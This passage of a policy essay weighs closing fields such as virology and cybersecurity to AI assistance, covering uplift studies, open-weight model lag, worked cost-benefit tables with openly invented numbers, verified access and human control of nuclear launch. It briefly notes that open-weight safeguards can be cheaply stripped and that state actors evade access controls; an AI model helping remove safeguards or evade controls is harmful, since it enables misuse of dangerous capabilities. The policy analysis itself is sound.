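Amazon's response to its own study shows that a company can restrict one kind of help without closing the whole field. Amazon trained the model against the specific kinds of radiological assistance that had helped people, and updated its content filter. In new tests the model no longer passed the threshold. But those tests measured only dangerous help, so they don't show whether the model still helps a hospital physicist plan radiotherapy.

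The line between harmful and useful work is harder to draw in biology, and reducing false positives does not remove the overlap. In May, Anthropic's classifier flagged a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya virus. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* notes that no treatment for the virus is licensed, so there are good medical reasons to study it. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, called the situation "incredibly nuanced". Two honest reviewers could disagree about which side of the line the application falls on.

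A restriction can work even if its boundary is imperfect, just as a speed limit can work even though it catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. The boundary's mistakes must do less harm than the restriction prevents. If the field overlaps so much with ordinary work that the mistakes would do more harm, a developer should restrict something smaller.

One option is to restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which the model works in the background and the customer sees only its results, such as a list of suggested patches. The customer cannot ask for an exploit. A skilled attacker can sometimes work out a flaw from the patch that repairs it, but that takes more effort than asking for a finished attack. A similar service for biologists could return a list of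 promising drug compounds, though it would be of little use to a virologist who wants to know how a virus works.

### Other models and the value of delay

Many opponents accept everything so far but say that the restriction is pointless because people can use another model. The UK institute's December 2025 report put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the model's safeguards cheaply.

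Access to specialised tools may also be hard to restrict. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test that AISI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, AI agents tried to rebuild three biological tools from published descriptions. They came close to matching the performance of a protein-design tool, and on one measure they matched or exceeded the published results of a molecule-generating tool. No attempt to rebuild the third tool clearly succeeded. The agents received the training data and other resources they needed, so the test gives more reason to protect data than to hide code.

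Open-weight developers use the existence of other models as an argument. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judged the added biological risk of the company's first open-weight model by comparing it with Kimi K3, which was already available. In a test with 20 people, neither model gave material help. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, the total risk can keep rising through increases that each look small.

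Supporters of restriction have a good reply, which is that a delay has value even if it ends. Suppose that people with harmful intentions cannot use the best closed model and switch to an open one that is d years behind. Suppose also that the risk from the best available model is multiplied by g every year. The share of the risk that remains is then

1 / g^d

| Yearly growth in risk | Remaining with a 4-month gap | Remaining with a 6-month gap | Remaining with an 8-month gap |
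|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 56% (g = 1.56) | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Fourfold (g = 4) | 63% | 50% | 40% |

If models are quickly becoming more dangerous, even a short gap prevents a large part of the risk for as long as developers keep restricting each new model. If an older model can already do everything an attacker needs, the gap prevents nothing. The calculation assumes that every attacker switches at once, which makes restrictions look somewhat weaker than they are, and that no attacker gets into the restricted model, which makes them look stronger than they are.

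The case for a restriction depends heavily on who the attacker is. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. Anthropic's experience supports this. Bettelheim and Owens quote its conclusion that significant dual-use research is linked to state actors "who routinely evade our access controls". A restriction on one company's model is therefore best justified as protection against individuals and small groups with few alternatives.

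The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. If open models were four to eight months behind, that head start would last until sometime between August and December. By August, Anthropic reported that it had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through the project and had helped to scan and patch widely used programs. It then added $35 million in credits for similar work and began to offer Mythos 5 through security products.

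Those reports describe effort, and Anthropic's August update doesn't include the number outsiders would need to judge the head start, which is how many serious flaws defenders repaired before attackers could have found them. The project also helped the selected organisations first. A small hospital benefited only if one of them fixed a program the hospital used and its staff then installed the update. Still, the idea is sound for software, because a few months are enough to repair many flaws and a repair can protect millions of users.

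There are fewer ways to use the same few months in biology. Governments could improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, but a new vaccine factory takes much longer to build. A delay in virology is therefore less useful unless somebody has a plan for using the time or developers can extend the delay from one model to the next.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can increase danger. People who cannot get open models legally and have no supervised alternative may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or providers in countries with looser rules. Authorities then see less of what they do. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools, and a US case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips.

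These examples show that people get around rules when they badly want what the rules forbid, but they are weak evidence of how a would-be poisoner behaves. Someone who moves from a monitored, powerful model to an unmonitored, weaker one gains privacy and loses ability, so the total danger may rise or fall. The loss of ability probably matters more for a beginner who depends on good advice, while an expert who wants to work unnoticed may accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy.

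Gomes proposes putting safeguards into AI chips, which could record large training runs and report regularly to an authority. Gomes acknowledges that most of the chips already in use would lack these features for years. A small retraining job that removes a model's safeguards could also fall below the limit for reporting. Gomes makes a more immediately useful point in arguing that a restriction should come with a supervised way to get access. This supports access for verified users and is compatible with closing the field to everybody else.

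### What a closed field costs

The most obvious drawback of closing a field to AI is lost medical research. A crop-protection exercise gives some idea of how much a capable model can matter. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, each with a biologist and a language model specialist. Anthropic reports that seven of the nine participants who answered said they could not have completed the task without the model. This was their opinion, and they had done the task only with the model, so the true effect could be smaller. The two teams with a plant disease specialist did slightly better than the three without one, the reverse of the pattern in the company's earlier exercise, but exercises this small cannot show conclusively how much expertise a model replaces.

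Restrictions can also weaken defence. In Issues in Science and Technology, Edward You argues that people should pay at least as much attention to AI's uses in biosecurity as to its threats. If a vaccine scientist obeys a restriction while an attacker uses an open model, the restriction gives the attacker an advantage. Verified access prevents this only for defenders who can get it.

Scientists who do get access become more dependent on a few companies. This is risky even without a dispute like the one in June, because companies regularly retire their models. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of the language-processing papers that used closed models relied on at least one version whose retirement its maker had since announced. About a third relied on a version that its maker had already shut down, so other researchers can no longer repeat those experiments through an official service. A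 virologist who runs an open model on her own computer avoids this problem, but she would lose that protection if governments also banned open models in her field.

Closing a field to AI burdens some countries more than others. Gomes cites research that found only 30 countries host public cloud services with chips suited to AI, and argues that open models are among the few ways for poorer countries to build AI of their own. But somebody has to pay for the computers that run open models, which may be why Dong and colleagues found that countries whose papers made more use of open-weight models tended to be richer. Use of closed models had a weaker link to wealth, since customers need only an internet connection and a subscription. A laboratory in a poor country may therefore depend on closed models, which a developer can stop it from using.

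Supporters can answer most of these objections by changing the restriction. Developers can narrow it, pay for access for scientists who can't afford it, and let trusted regional bodies vet local scientists. Gomes proposes that institutions such as the African Union play a similar role in checking AI chips. These measures keep the restriction but reduce the harm it does, provided that somebody funds them. If a developer promises access to legitimate scientists but has no staff to read their applications, those scientists still can't use the system.

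### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show what the disagreement is about. Suppose unrestricted access to a model creates a 1 in 10,000 risk each year that someone uses it to start a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year. If 80% of that risk would persist through other models, a restriction would save 200 lives a year on average. All these numbers are invented, though the table above shows one way to arrive at the 80%.

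The restriction also slows research. Suppose that each year it delays, by one week, a new drug that will save 10,000 lives a year. The delay costs about 192 lives, so the restriction saves only eight more people than it kills. In general, the net number of lives saved is

p × D × (1 − s) − L

where p is the yearly risk, D is the number of deaths if the disaster happens, s is the share of the risk that persists through other models, and L is the number of lives lost to slower research. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

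| Changed input | Lives saved by the restriction | Lives lost to slower research | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 192 | +8 |
| Risk of 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 192 | +1,808 |
| Risk of 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 192 | −172 |
| 100 million deaths | 2,000 | 192 | +1,808 |
| 1 million deaths | 20 | 192 | −172 |
| 50% of the risk persists | 500 | 192 | +308 |
| 95% of the risk persists | 50 | 192 | −142 |
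| Drug delayed by one day | 200 | 27 | +173 |
| Drug delayed by four weeks | 200 | 767 | −567 |

The yearly risk is the least certain of these inputs, and it affects the result as much as the death toll does. If both could be ten times too high or too low, the restriction might save anywhere from 2 to 20,000 lives a year. Someone who already favours or opposes the restriction can easily find a defensible number to support that view. The uplift studies don't provide a figure for the yearly risk, because they don't show how many people would try to start a pandemic.

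The persistent share usually gets too little attention. When it rises from 80% to 95%, the restriction loses three-quarters of its benefit but hinders researchers just as much. A limit that made sense when only one company had a capable model can therefore become harmful within months. Developers should check what open models can do whenever they review a restriction.

The result also depends on natural outbreaks, so a restriction on virology is worth having only if it barely slows vaccine research. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a natural pandemic that would also kill 10 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths a year. If the restriction slowed vaccine research enough to raise that toll by just 0.2%, it would cause another 200 expected deaths a year and cancel its whole benefit.

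Verified access changes the calculation more than most arguments about the risk do. Suppose it lets 90% of the affected research go ahead on time, cutting the yearly loss from the drug delay from 192 lives to about 19. Suppose also that a few dangerous people pass the check, so 82% of the risk persists instead of 80%. The restriction would then save 180 lives, for a net gain of 161. Even if the check let in enough dangerous people that 90% of the risk persisted, the net gain would be 81, still much better than the original eight.

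### Decisions that belong to people

Some people would keep certain decisions away from AI however well it performed. The usual example is launching nuclear weapons, which they would not leave to an AI system even if it made fewer mistakes than any president. Their claim does not depend on the five premises, and the existence of other models would not weaken it.

On this reasoning, anyone who orders deaths on that scale should understand what she is doing, be able to refuse, and have to answer for it to other people. An elected president gets her authority from voters, who can question her and remove her from office. An AI system has no such authority, and punishing it would be meaningless. If it launched the weapons, its engineers, the commanders and the president could all truthfully say that they had not made the decision.

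The argument is stronger as a claim about who may decide to attack than as a claim about whom to punish afterwards. The president could switch the system on and accept responsibility in advance for whatever it did, but she would be approving an attack without knowing when it would happen, whom it would kill or what had provoked it. Most people would not accept that from a general who signed a blank order. Punishment afterwards may also be impossible, because a nuclear war might leave no court to hear the case.

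Supporters of closing some fields to AI often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. His case is good evidence for keeping people involved while machines are unreliable. It does not support excluding AI even if it were perfectly reliable, because a warning system that reliable would have given him nothing to correct.

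The stronger claim, that humans should keep the decision "however well AI performs", could mean accepting many more expected deaths. Suppose that human control leads to a mistaken nuclear war once in 10,000 years on average, that an AI system would halve that rate, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. Keeping the decision with humans would then mean 5,000 more expected deaths a year. Anyone who holds the stronger claim has to accept those deaths, and ten times as many if the numbers were worse. Some will accept them because they think being killed by a machine's decision is a wrong in itself. Many others would probably abandon the claim at some point.

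Nobody can show that an AI system would do better than people. There have been no full nuclear wars to learn from, and simulations test a system only in situations their designers imagined. This lack of evidence is a very good reason to keep the decision with people, though the reason would weaken if evidence became available. For now, both arguments support leaving the decision to people.

The rule means little if the human only confirms what a machine recommends. For the decision to be her own, a president needs time to think, evidence from outside that system, and a real possibility of saying no. The US policy in section 1638 requires a human action but doesn't guarantee these conditions.

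The argument also applies to other decisions in which someone exercises authority over people's lives, such as sending a person to prison. It is not a reason to close virology to AI, because a scientist can take responsibility for an experiment that an AI system designed, as long as she understands the experiment well enough to reject it.
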